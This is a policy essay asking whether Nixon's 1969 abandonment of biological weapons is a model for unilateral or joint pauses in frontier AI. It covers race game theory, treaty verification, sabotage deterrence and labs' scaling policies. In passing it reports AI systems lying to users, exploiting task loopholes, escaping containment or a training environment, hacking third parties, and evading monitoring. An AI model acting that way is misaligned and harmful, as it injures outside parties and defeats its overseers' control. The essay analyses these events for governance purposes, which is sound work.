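Nixon's advisers distrusted biological weapons partly because nobody could be sure where a disease would spread. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) extends this reasoning much further. She argues that a superintelligent system that would probably destroy the world when its owner asked it to do something is as useless to its owner as a machine for spreading caviar on roads. People might build it by mistake, but no economic or military force would compel them to.

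The way developers make current AI systems gives some support to the claim that they cannot control such systems. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that an automated process shapes an AI model's behaviour by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, instead of engineers writing it line by line. Nobody can say with certainty why the resulting model made a particular choice. Users can still find inputs that get round a developer's limits fairly easily. Models also exploit loopholes in their tasks and sometimes lie to users, despite their developers' efforts to stop them.

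More serious failures occurred in 2026. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, refers to internal models that "escaped containment and hacked third parties." It warns that models could soon become too capable for people to understand and control, and that losing control of them could lead to cyberattacks that cripple critical infrastructure.

These cases are good evidence that developers have not always kept their models contained, but weaker evidence that such models make poor weapons. A model that can hack outside organisations is clearly capable of attack, and a military commander might conclude that the technology was valuable and needed better safeguards. Grace's argument concerns future systems that would be far more capable and might resist correction, and the 2026 incidents do not establish that developers will be unable to control those systems.

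The 1969 decision depended less on biological weapons being uncontrollable than Nixon's public statement suggested, because nuclear weapons would have made them unnecessary even if commanders could control them perfectly. The argument about AI holds only if AI is uncontrollable.

### What a rival's project changes

People often describe AI development as an arms race, in which each side does better by building, no matter what the other side does. Grace tests this with a simple game. A player who builds loses 1 unit. If only one player builds, that player takes 10 units from the other. In her version with a risk of disaster, if anyone builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that everything is destroyed and each player loses 10 units. The table shows the average result for one player.

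| Grace's game, with a 50 per cent risk of disaster | Rival builds | Rival does not build |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | −6 | −1 |
| **Do not build** | −10 | 0 |

Each player now does best by copying the other. Carlsmith reaches the same result with different numbers. Suppose the risk of human extinction is 50 per cent if a country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush has a reason to rush too. If it expects the rival to hold back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, and winning may not be worth that.

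This argument supports restraint only if the other side also holds back. The reasoning of 1969 was stronger, because the critics held that the United States was better off giving up its weapons even if the Soviet Union kept its own. In Grace's game, a player whose rival is already building does better to hold back only if the chance of disaster is above 90 per cent. Below that, the player loses less by building too.

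The result changes if a second project adds danger of its own. Carlsmith raises this possibility, since one developer's safety methods might fail when another's would have worked. Let *p* be the chance that any one project ends in disaster, and suppose the two projects fail independently. The second project then adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the total risk. Let *L* be the loss from disaster, and keep Grace's figures of 10 for being beaten by a rival and 1 for the cost of building. Against a rival that is already building, holding back is better when

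*L* × *p*(1 − *p*) > 10(1 − *p*) − 1.

The left side is the harm from the added danger. The right side is the loss a player avoids by not being beaten, minus the cost of building. If *p* is 10 per cent, holding back is better once *L* exceeds about 89, meaning that disaster is more than roughly nine times as bad as being beaten. Many people would say that human extinction is far more than nine times as bad as living in a world led by a rival power. On that view, a country should stop even if its rival does not, and even though the risk from each project is fairly low.

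The argument's weak point is its assumption that the two projects succeed or fail independently. If both sides use similar methods, their projects will probably succeed or fail together, and the second adds little danger. If they always fail together, the threshold returns to 90 per cent, however terrible the disaster would be. The case for stopping alone therefore depends heavily on how much risk a second developer adds, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

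Grace also offers a more practical reason to hold back. A developer that leaves the race can put its effort into safety research, which its rivals may use. In one of her models, the risks are modest, the rival spends nothing on safety, and only half the value of the developer's safety work reaches the rival. The developer still does best by putting everything into safety and giving up any chance of winning. Grace warns that her models are crude and that small changes to the numbers can reverse this result. But this model resembles 1969 more closely than the simple game does, because the United States kept working on defence after it stopped making biological weapons.

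### Showing others the way

In 1969 Meselson and other scientists warned that American research would teach other countries to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The same could be true of AI, where rivals catch up quickly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. The paper uses this to argue against scrapping regulation for speed, but does not call for a halt. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) puts the American lead over China at around seven months.

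If a lead lasts only months, the first country to build a dangerous system gains a brief advantage and then faces rivals who have one too. That supports stopping, but it also suggests that a leader who stops will not delay the technology for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months after an American pause began. Chinese developers might then slow down if they had been relying on American work to show them what was possible, but the size of the current gap does not show how much they rely on it.

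A leader might also influence others by making the work less respectable. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Rick Korzekwa (2023) of the research group AI Impacts describes how climate scientists long avoided research on geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. This shows that a prominent figure can do much to end restraint, but starting it may be harder in a field that already employs many people. Korzekwa doubts that a research taboo would work as well for AI.

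### Whether older weapons would still deter a rival

Nixon could give up biological weapons because the United States had nuclear weapons. In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Bidgood and Revill (2026) treat the large US nuclear arsenal as one of the conditions that made the renunciation logical.

The United States still has its nuclear arsenal. If it stopped training more capable models tomorrow, it could still destroy any country that attacked it, and it could keep using its existing AI for defence. For today's systems, this is probably the closest parallel with 1969.

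The parallel with 1969 may not last. Scher and colleagues warn that advanced AI could undermine nuclear deterrence and tempt governments to strike first. If a rival could use AI to find missile submarines or disable command systems, American nuclear weapons would no longer make up for American restraint. Vannoy worried in 1969 that arms control would weaken the nuclear deterrent, but in the case of AI a rival's technology might weaken it. A government that had stopped developing frontier AI could threaten to sabotage a rival's project before it reached that point. Carlsmith thinks such a system of threats would be dangerously unstable, partly because countries might learn to defend against sabotage.

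An AI company's closest equivalent to a deterrent is the income from models it already sells, which could keep it in business for a while after it stopped training better ones. But customers would leave as competitors improved, so a company would find it much harder than the United States did in 1969 to give up a technology and keep its position.

### Who uses the biological weapons precedent

People who cite biological weapons in debates about AI often want to show that governments can hold back a technology at all. Few use them to argue that one side should stop alone. Grace lists biological weapons, along with human cloning and nuclear power, among technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, but adds a doubt: "or maybe these just aren't useful." The AI Impacts wiki has a similar list, which includes biological weapons "in some countries and at some times."

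Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has gathered the broadest collection of such cases, with about 160 candidates, many of which still need proper study. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he warns against assuming that a technology was worthless because a government abandoned it. People forget the weapons that countries dropped, or decide afterwards that they would never have worked. The American biological programme partly supports his warning, since Nixon ended it after successful field trials.

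Maas also lists features that made it easier for one country to stop alone: a long and uncertain path to success with no profitable uses along the way, control by a single institution, and public dislike of the technology. The American biological programme largely fits, because the army ran it, nobody made money from the weapons and most people found them repellent. Maas thinks these features are absent or weaker for AI.

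Writers on international agreements learn most from what happened after 1969. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security arrangements and treats the Biological Weapons Convention as the cautionary example, because it had no inspections and failed to detect the Soviet programme. Korzekwa calls the Soviet programme the best example he knows of a government secretly defying a strong norm.

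Finke studied how treaties end and found that none of those he surveyed, including the Biological Weapons Convention, sets out conditions under which the whole agreement would lapse. Most instead explain how a single member can leave. The lack of an end condition suits a ban on biological weapons, which nobody expects to become safe, but many supporters of a pause in AI want development to resume one day. Finke suggests a fixed period of restraint, during which a new organisation would work out when to relax the limits. Members could leave at four months' notice, compared with three under the Biological Weapons Convention. Four months is about the time the fastest builders have needed to complete a large AI data centre.

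The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asks governments to agree on limits that AI must not cross. According to *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda linked to the campaign, the signers include 12 Nobel laureates and 10 former heads of state and ministers. The organisers cited the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that hostile powers can cooperate. In an online discussion, a reader objected that the treaty had no means of verification and that the Soviet Union had broken it on a huge scale. The organisers replied that they knew this, which was why they had asked for verification and enforcement. The history supports both sides, because rivals did sign the treaty but their signatures did not ensure that they would keep it.

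Some who cite the precedent are sceptical of applying it to AI. James Lewis, in CEPA's *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, argues that AI is not a weapon and that nobody yet understands it well enough to set lasting thresholds. He would rather add to existing treaties, such as the ban on biological weapons, than negotiate a new one for AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and fellow campaigners want a narrower ban, on lethal autonomous weapons, modelled on the biological and chemical treaties. It would not cover general-purpose AI.

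### Stopping alone or stopping together

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways for a developer to stop alone. A developer that is well ahead can "burn" its lead, using the spare time to work on safety without falling behind. A developer can also drop out of the race and let others overtake it. It might do this because it refuses to risk being the one that destroys humanity, or because it wants to follow the policy it hopes everyone in its position would follow. Carlsmith sees real advantages in both options, since a cautious developer needs nobody's permission to take them. But a lead may give a developer very little time, and those who stay in the race remain as dangerous as before.

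Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want a joint halt. They think even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable and that developers are not on course to make superintelligence safe. They argue that if only the cautious stop, everyone else will carry on. Their draft treaty would create a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would press other countries to join and might keep the limits in place for decades.

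The treaty would restrict computing power, because progress in AI depends partly on large numbers of specialised chips. It would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The limits are low because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit. The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, but it would stop nearly all frontier training, though people could still use existing models.

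Treaty members would check on one another by tracking the specialised chips that large training runs need. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would at first need continuing access to the chips. The treaty would also restrict research on better training methods, since these could make a small run as dangerous as a large one. By the proposal's own account, the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and the United States would lose its lead.

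Like the critics of biological weapons in 1969, the MIRI authors think the weapon they oppose, superintelligence, would be worthless to whoever built it. But they share the Joint Chiefs' distrust of rivals, so they insist on reciprocity and inspections. This combination makes sense if one reckless project anywhere could kill everyone. Nixon could rely on nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet germ attack, but a threat of retaliation offers no protection against a system that its own builders cannot control.

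Anthropic also prefers to act with others. In June 2026 it called for leading laboratories to coordinate a slowdown or pause. According to a summary from Fudan University, it said one laboratory pausing alone would achieve much less. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) dismisses the proposal as a more rational-sounding version of the pause that campaigners demanded in 2023.

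A supporter of unilateral restraint can answer that somebody has to move first. Carlsmith points out that when each side does best by copying the other, a country can start a race by assuming that its rival will race. A credible sign of willingness to stop makes cooperation more likely. Bidgood and Revill give the example of 1991, when President George Bush announced large cuts in short-range nuclear weapons. Bush proposed that the Soviet Union take similar steps, but was prepared to make the American cuts even if it did not. Gorbachev announced cuts of his own about a week later. By then both countries had largely finished modernising their nuclear forces. Bidgood and Revill suggest that such gestures may work better when development has levelled off, which has not happened with AI.

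Gorbachev had less success earlier, in 1985, when he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. Reagan's officials called the moratorium propaganda, partly because they believed the Soviet Union had just completed a round of testing and had nothing to lose by stopping. An AI company that announced a pause soon after finishing its largest model would raise the same suspicion.

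## The case against the comparison, and the questions that decide it

The first objection to using Nixon's decision as a model for frontier AI is that he gave up weapons most of his advisers thought useless. Hardly anyone thinks frontier AI is useless.

### What a country would be giving up

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains why governments will want the most capable systems. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect a country's economic power to depend increasingly on how many advanced AI chips it has, because AI agents running on those chips could do the work of skilled employees. They also think a superintelligent system could speed up all later weapons research. Armies want some of the abilities that worry safety researchers,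 such as hacking and operating without supervision.

Even companies that ask for restraint insist on AI's value, whereas the Joint Chiefs never made a similar claim for biological weapons. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on superintelligence in the company's post *People must remain in control of the future*, but they also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI."

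Supporters of a halt can reply that a country would not have to give up AI as a whole. Under a capability limit, it would keep its existing models, and its businesses and armed forces could go on finding uses for them for years. It would lose only the extra benefit of more capable systems, and much of that benefit is imaginary if nobody can control them. This argument is strong against a system that is very likely to escape control, but weaker against the next model, which will probably be a little more useful and a little more dangerous than the last one. Someone has to weigh that added benefit against the added danger, whereas the critics of biological weapons in 1969 had no great benefit to consider.

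### Deterrence by sabotage

Advanced AI might weaken the nuclear deterrent that Nixon relied on. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two advantages it could bring. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could cripple its rivals, for instance by destroying their infrastructure with a cyberweapon, but could not disable their nuclear weapons. A "strategic monopoly" would let it defeat those weapons too, by finding submarines and mobile launchers or by stopping any missiles fired in return. A president facing a rival with subnuclear dominance would have the choice General Wheeler warned of, between conventional force and nuclear war. Biological weapons offered nothing like a strategic monopoly in 1969, because they could not find submarines or stop missiles.

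Hendrycks and his co-authors propose a different deterrent, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a government has a reason to stop a rival from building superintelligence, because the rival could either lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and gain power over everyone else. The government can threaten sabotage, which might begin with covert operations that spoil training runs, go on to open cyberattacks, and end with bombing the data centres. Since each side can do this to the other, neither can expect to finish a bid for dominance.

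"Superintelligence Strategy" says the major AI powers are already in roughly this position. To keep it stable, the paper proposes that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. It also proposes restricting terrorists' access to chips and models.

A country that had stopped frontier development could make the same threat, because sabotage requires spies, hackers and missiles, but perhaps not a frontier model. The scheme is therefore the most developed answer to the claim that nothing would protect a country that stopped. The paper proposing it does not use it that way, since it recommends that states keep competing, short of a bid for dominance.

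Nuclear deterrence lets a government wait for an attack before it retaliates, but under this scheme it has to sabotage an AI project before the project succeeds, relying on an intelligence estimate. The CIA could not tell Nixon what biological weapons the Soviet Union had, and in 2003 the United States went to war partly over weapons plants that did not exist. An official who misjudged a rival's progress might bomb a data centre unnecessarily, or let the decisive training run go ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Leaders might hesitate over data centres too, and a rival that expected them to hesitate would have less reason to stop.

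### A lead that might last

A Soviet lead in biological weapons would have been unpleasant for the United States but not decisive. A lead in AI could be decisive if AI systems took over the research that produces better AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues call this an "intelligence recursion". They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, all working together. Even if the copies together sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year.

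If AI progress sped up tenfold, the seven-month American lead that Finke reports would equal nearly six years of progress at today's rate. Hendrycks and colleagues think the first country to reach that speed might keep its advantage "for years—or indefinitely." In 1969 the Joint Chiefs complained that rebuilding an abandoned biological programme would take two or three years, but a country that abandoned frontier AI at the wrong moment might never catch up.

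But the speed that would make the lead valuable would also make the system hard to control, and a winner who loses control doesn't benefit from the lead. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves think that losing control is "highly likely and the default" if people start a recursion at full speed with today's safeguards. If the recursion is slow enough to manage, rivals have more time to catch up. The objection is therefore strongest if AI research speeds up enough to leave rivals behind but not so much that the leader loses control, and nobody knows how wide that range is.

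Governments might race even if they thought it narrow. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials would accept a 10 per cent or greater risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, that a rival's lead without a catastrophe would do 20, and that racing carries a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the country stops alone, the risk falls, but the rival takes the lead whenever there is no catastrophe.

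| Illustration with invented numbers | Risk of catastrophe | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 30% | 0.3 × 100 = 30 |
| Stop alone, with a small effect on risk | 20% | 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 20 = 36 |
| Stop alone, with a large effect on risk | 10% | 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 28 |

Racing looks better if stopping alone cuts the risk only to 20 per cent, and stopping looks better if it cuts the risk to 10 per cent. To find the break-even risk *p*, set the two losses equal:

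100*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 30, so *p* = 12.5 per cent.

A country that stops alone would therefore have to remove more than half of the total risk. By the critics' numbers for 1969, the United States was better off renouncing biological weapons whatever Moscow did, so nobody had to estimate how much safer the world would become.

The example is biased towards racing because it assumes that a country that races always stays ahead. If it had only an even chance of staying ahead, the times when the rival wins safely would add 0.7 × 0.5 × 20, or 7, to the expected loss from racing, bringing it to 37. The break-even risk would rise to about 21 per cent, so stopping would be slightly better even in the case where it cut the risk only to 20 per cent.

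### Companies and investors

The biological programme cost $36.4 million a year, and nobody made money from the weapons. *AI*, a newsletter comparison of the two leading American developers (Parekh, 2026), values Anthropic at about $1.2 trillion, with annual revenue of around $81 billion and commitments to pay $895 billion for computing power. It values OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, with revenue of around $70 billion and commitments of $750 billion. The companies made those commitments on the assumption that they would keep growing. A company that stopped might have to pay for data centres it no longer needed while its customers moved to a competitor. Its shareholders, suppliers and staff would have reasons to resist, as would politicians in places that depended on the investment.

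The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. The first was that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. The second was that governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness. The third was that a company could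 not meet some of the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who thought it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

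The new policy still required Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first was when it was developing a highly capable model and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. The second was when it had strong evidence that all its competitors at that level had contained the risk of catastrophe and its own safeguards were worse than theirs. Anthropic had moved from something like Nixon's position to something like that of the Joint Chiefs, who would give up a weapon only if the other side did. It published three more versions of the policy by the end of May.

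The most serious criticism of the change is that neither situation covers a close race against a careless rival, which is where a promise to stop would matter most. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a lead. According to Semafor, a board member contrasted the new flexibility with "tying [ourselves] to the mast." But Odysseus had himself tied there because he knew he would later want to break free. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused and others did not, had "not yet arisen", so it dropped the promise before anyone had tested it. In its defence, a promise that a company expects to break is worth little, and Anthropic was at least open about the change.

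OpenAI and Anthropic did slow down later in the year. When one of its agents escaped a closed training environment in September, OpenAI temporarily stopped work on its strongest models, which it says came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) had already reported a partial pause after OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as believing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep going at full speed for much longer.

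On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Amodei wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Parekh gives the best models of the two companies the same capability score, so Anthropic could fall behind during a six-week delay.

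These delays show that a company worth more than a trillion dollars can hold back for a few weeks without a law or treaty, but both companies meant to resume, and their investors might not accept a halt with no end date. A government could partly answer this objection by imposing the same limit on every company in its territory, so that none would lose customers to a domestic competitor. But foreign competitors would remain, and the companies could use their wealth to lobby against the limit.

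### Telling dangerous work from ordinary work

Defensive research on disease overlaps with weapons research, but a plant that fills bombs with anthrax is plainly a weapons plant. AI has no equivalent facility, because the same training run can produce a model that both repairs software and breaks into it. Safety researchers also need capable models to study. Critics can therefore argue that a ban on dangerous AI would stop either nearly all AI work or none of it.

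The obvious way round this is to limit capability, whatever the developer's purpose, and in late 2026 the leading companies began to argue about how to measure it. On 22 November Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, then

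perplexity = e raised to the average of −ln *p*.

A model that always gave the right word a one in eight chance would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower one. Researchers often use the exponent alone, which they call the loss. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge body of text. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, although competitors can see from them where it stands.

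Altman and Brockman built on this a week later. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and loosen those limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Constantin pointed out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Landymore mocked the head of one of the world's biggest AI companies for worrying about the pace of AI as if nobody could do anything about it.

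Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures, offered to work on shared measures and called loss "an excellent research tool", but he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, describes these drawbacks and includes his figures.

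Loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5 on a capability measure that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan's second point was that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. His third was that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that don't behave as people intended. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of practice environments contributed to recent incidents.

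In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress. He studied open-weight models, which anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52 per cent as fast as among the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, the cap would at most halve the speed of progress.

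Perplexity may still be a better measure than the amount of computation, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would limit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, who argues this. Much of the recent acceleration has come from getting more out of each unit of computing power, which a limit on computation alone would miss.

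Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also wants more attention to monitoring and to AI's share of the work of developing new models. Combining measures would make cheating harder than relying on any single number, but it would also leave more to argue about, as Anthropic found when it could not tell whether its own models had passed a biological threshold. Finke adds that companies with money at stake would work to satisfy the wording of any condition, whatever its purpose. So developers can define which systems are permitted and which are forbidden, but they would have to keep revising the definition.

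### Promises that nobody checks

The Soviet Union hid the scale of its cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention for more than fourteen years. A government would have more to gain by cheating on an AI agreement, because AI is worth more than biological weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues call a moratorium without verification "toothless", and expect each side to keep working because it fears the other's secret work. Altman and Brockman's plan, like the 1972 convention, names nobody to check compliance.

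Soviet cheating is a stronger argument against treaties without verification than against stopping unilaterally. A country that would be better off stopping even if its rival continued loses nothing when the rival does continue. Soviet cheating is a much stronger objection to the position of those who want to stop only because others have promised to, which now includes most people calling for restraint.

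They can answer that frontier training is easier to detect than germ research. A small laboratory can study anthrax, but a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites could easily spot a giant American project to build superintelligence. That advantage will shrink if better methods let developers train dangerous systems on fewer chips. Finke mentions a stricter arrangement, in which the members of an agreement would jointly hold digital keys to one another's AI data centres and could withhold them to stop a member that cheated. Without such an arrangement, he thinks a country's main reason to comply would be the damage a violation would do to its reputation, and it suffers that damage only if someone catches it.

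There is also reason to expect governments to demand better inspections for AI than they did for biological weapons in 1971. American officials accepted a treaty without inspections largely because they thought biological weapons had little use. Finke argues that states accepted inspectors under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because they strongly believed nuclear war was an unacceptable danger. Governments that feared AI as much might accept similar inspections. In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. But a government may resist inspectors because it thinks AI is too valuable to give up.

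### The questions that decide the matter

**How far would one party's halt lower the total risk?** In the illustration, stopping alone had to bring the risk below 12.5 per cent. Whether it could depends partly on whether developers' systems would fail together or separately. Researchers could test this by putting models from several companies through the same dangerous scenarios. If the models mostly failed in the same places, removing one developer would lower the risk very little. The effect of a halt also depends on how much rivals rely on the leader's discoveries. If Chinese progress slowed noticeably during a long American pause, that would be good evidence that it had depended on American discoveries. The delays of late 2026 are probably too short to show this.

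**How much is a lead worth?** This table changes only the loss from a rival's safe lead and keeps the other invented numbers the same.

| Cost of a rival's safe lead | Stopping alone is better if the risk falls below |
|---|---|
| 5 | 26% |
| 20 | 12.5% |
| 30 or more | No level of risk is low enough |

A government that expects to live reasonably well under a rival's lead can therefore stop for a modest gain in safety, while one that expects conquest should not stop alone. The decision depends partly on a judgement about the rival, which measuring AI can't provide, and partly on how long a lead would last. Leads will probably last if companies that automate more of their research pull steadily away from the others, but a lead is worth much less if rivals keep catching up within months, as they have so far. Tracking how much AI speeds up AI research, as Kaplan proposes, would provide some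 of the evidence.

**Would others follow?** Suppose that if both sides stopped, the risk would fall to 2 per cent and neither would have a lead, for an expected loss of 2. In the unfavourable case, where stopping alone leads to an expected loss of 36, stopping would still be better than racing if the chance that the rival followed was above about 18 per cent.

Companies have followed one another in small things. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within a few months of its first one, and Anthropic published its loss figures twelve days after OpenAI did. But a company gives up far less by publishing a policy or a graph than by stopping. A better test would be whether any competitor delays a large training run because Anthropic has delayed one, and the best test would be whether a leading Chinese developer does. If competitors use the six weeks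 to overtake Anthropic, that will be strong evidence against stopping first.

**Could anyone see cheating?** A secret violator might gain a larger lead than an open competitor, because nobody would be trying to catch up. If the harm from such a lead were 60 instead of 20, the harm from being cheated would be 68, with the other numbers unchanged. An agreement would then beat racing only while the chance of undetected cheating stayed below about 42 per cent, so inspections would have to work more often than not.

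Before signing an agreement, governments could test whether inspectors can detect a large training run. One team could try to hide one in a country that had agreed to the exercise, while another looked for it using chip sales, electricity records and satellite pictures. Developers would also have to establish the smallest training run that could produce a dangerous model. If a few dozen chips were enough, the run would be about as easy to hide as a biological laboratory.
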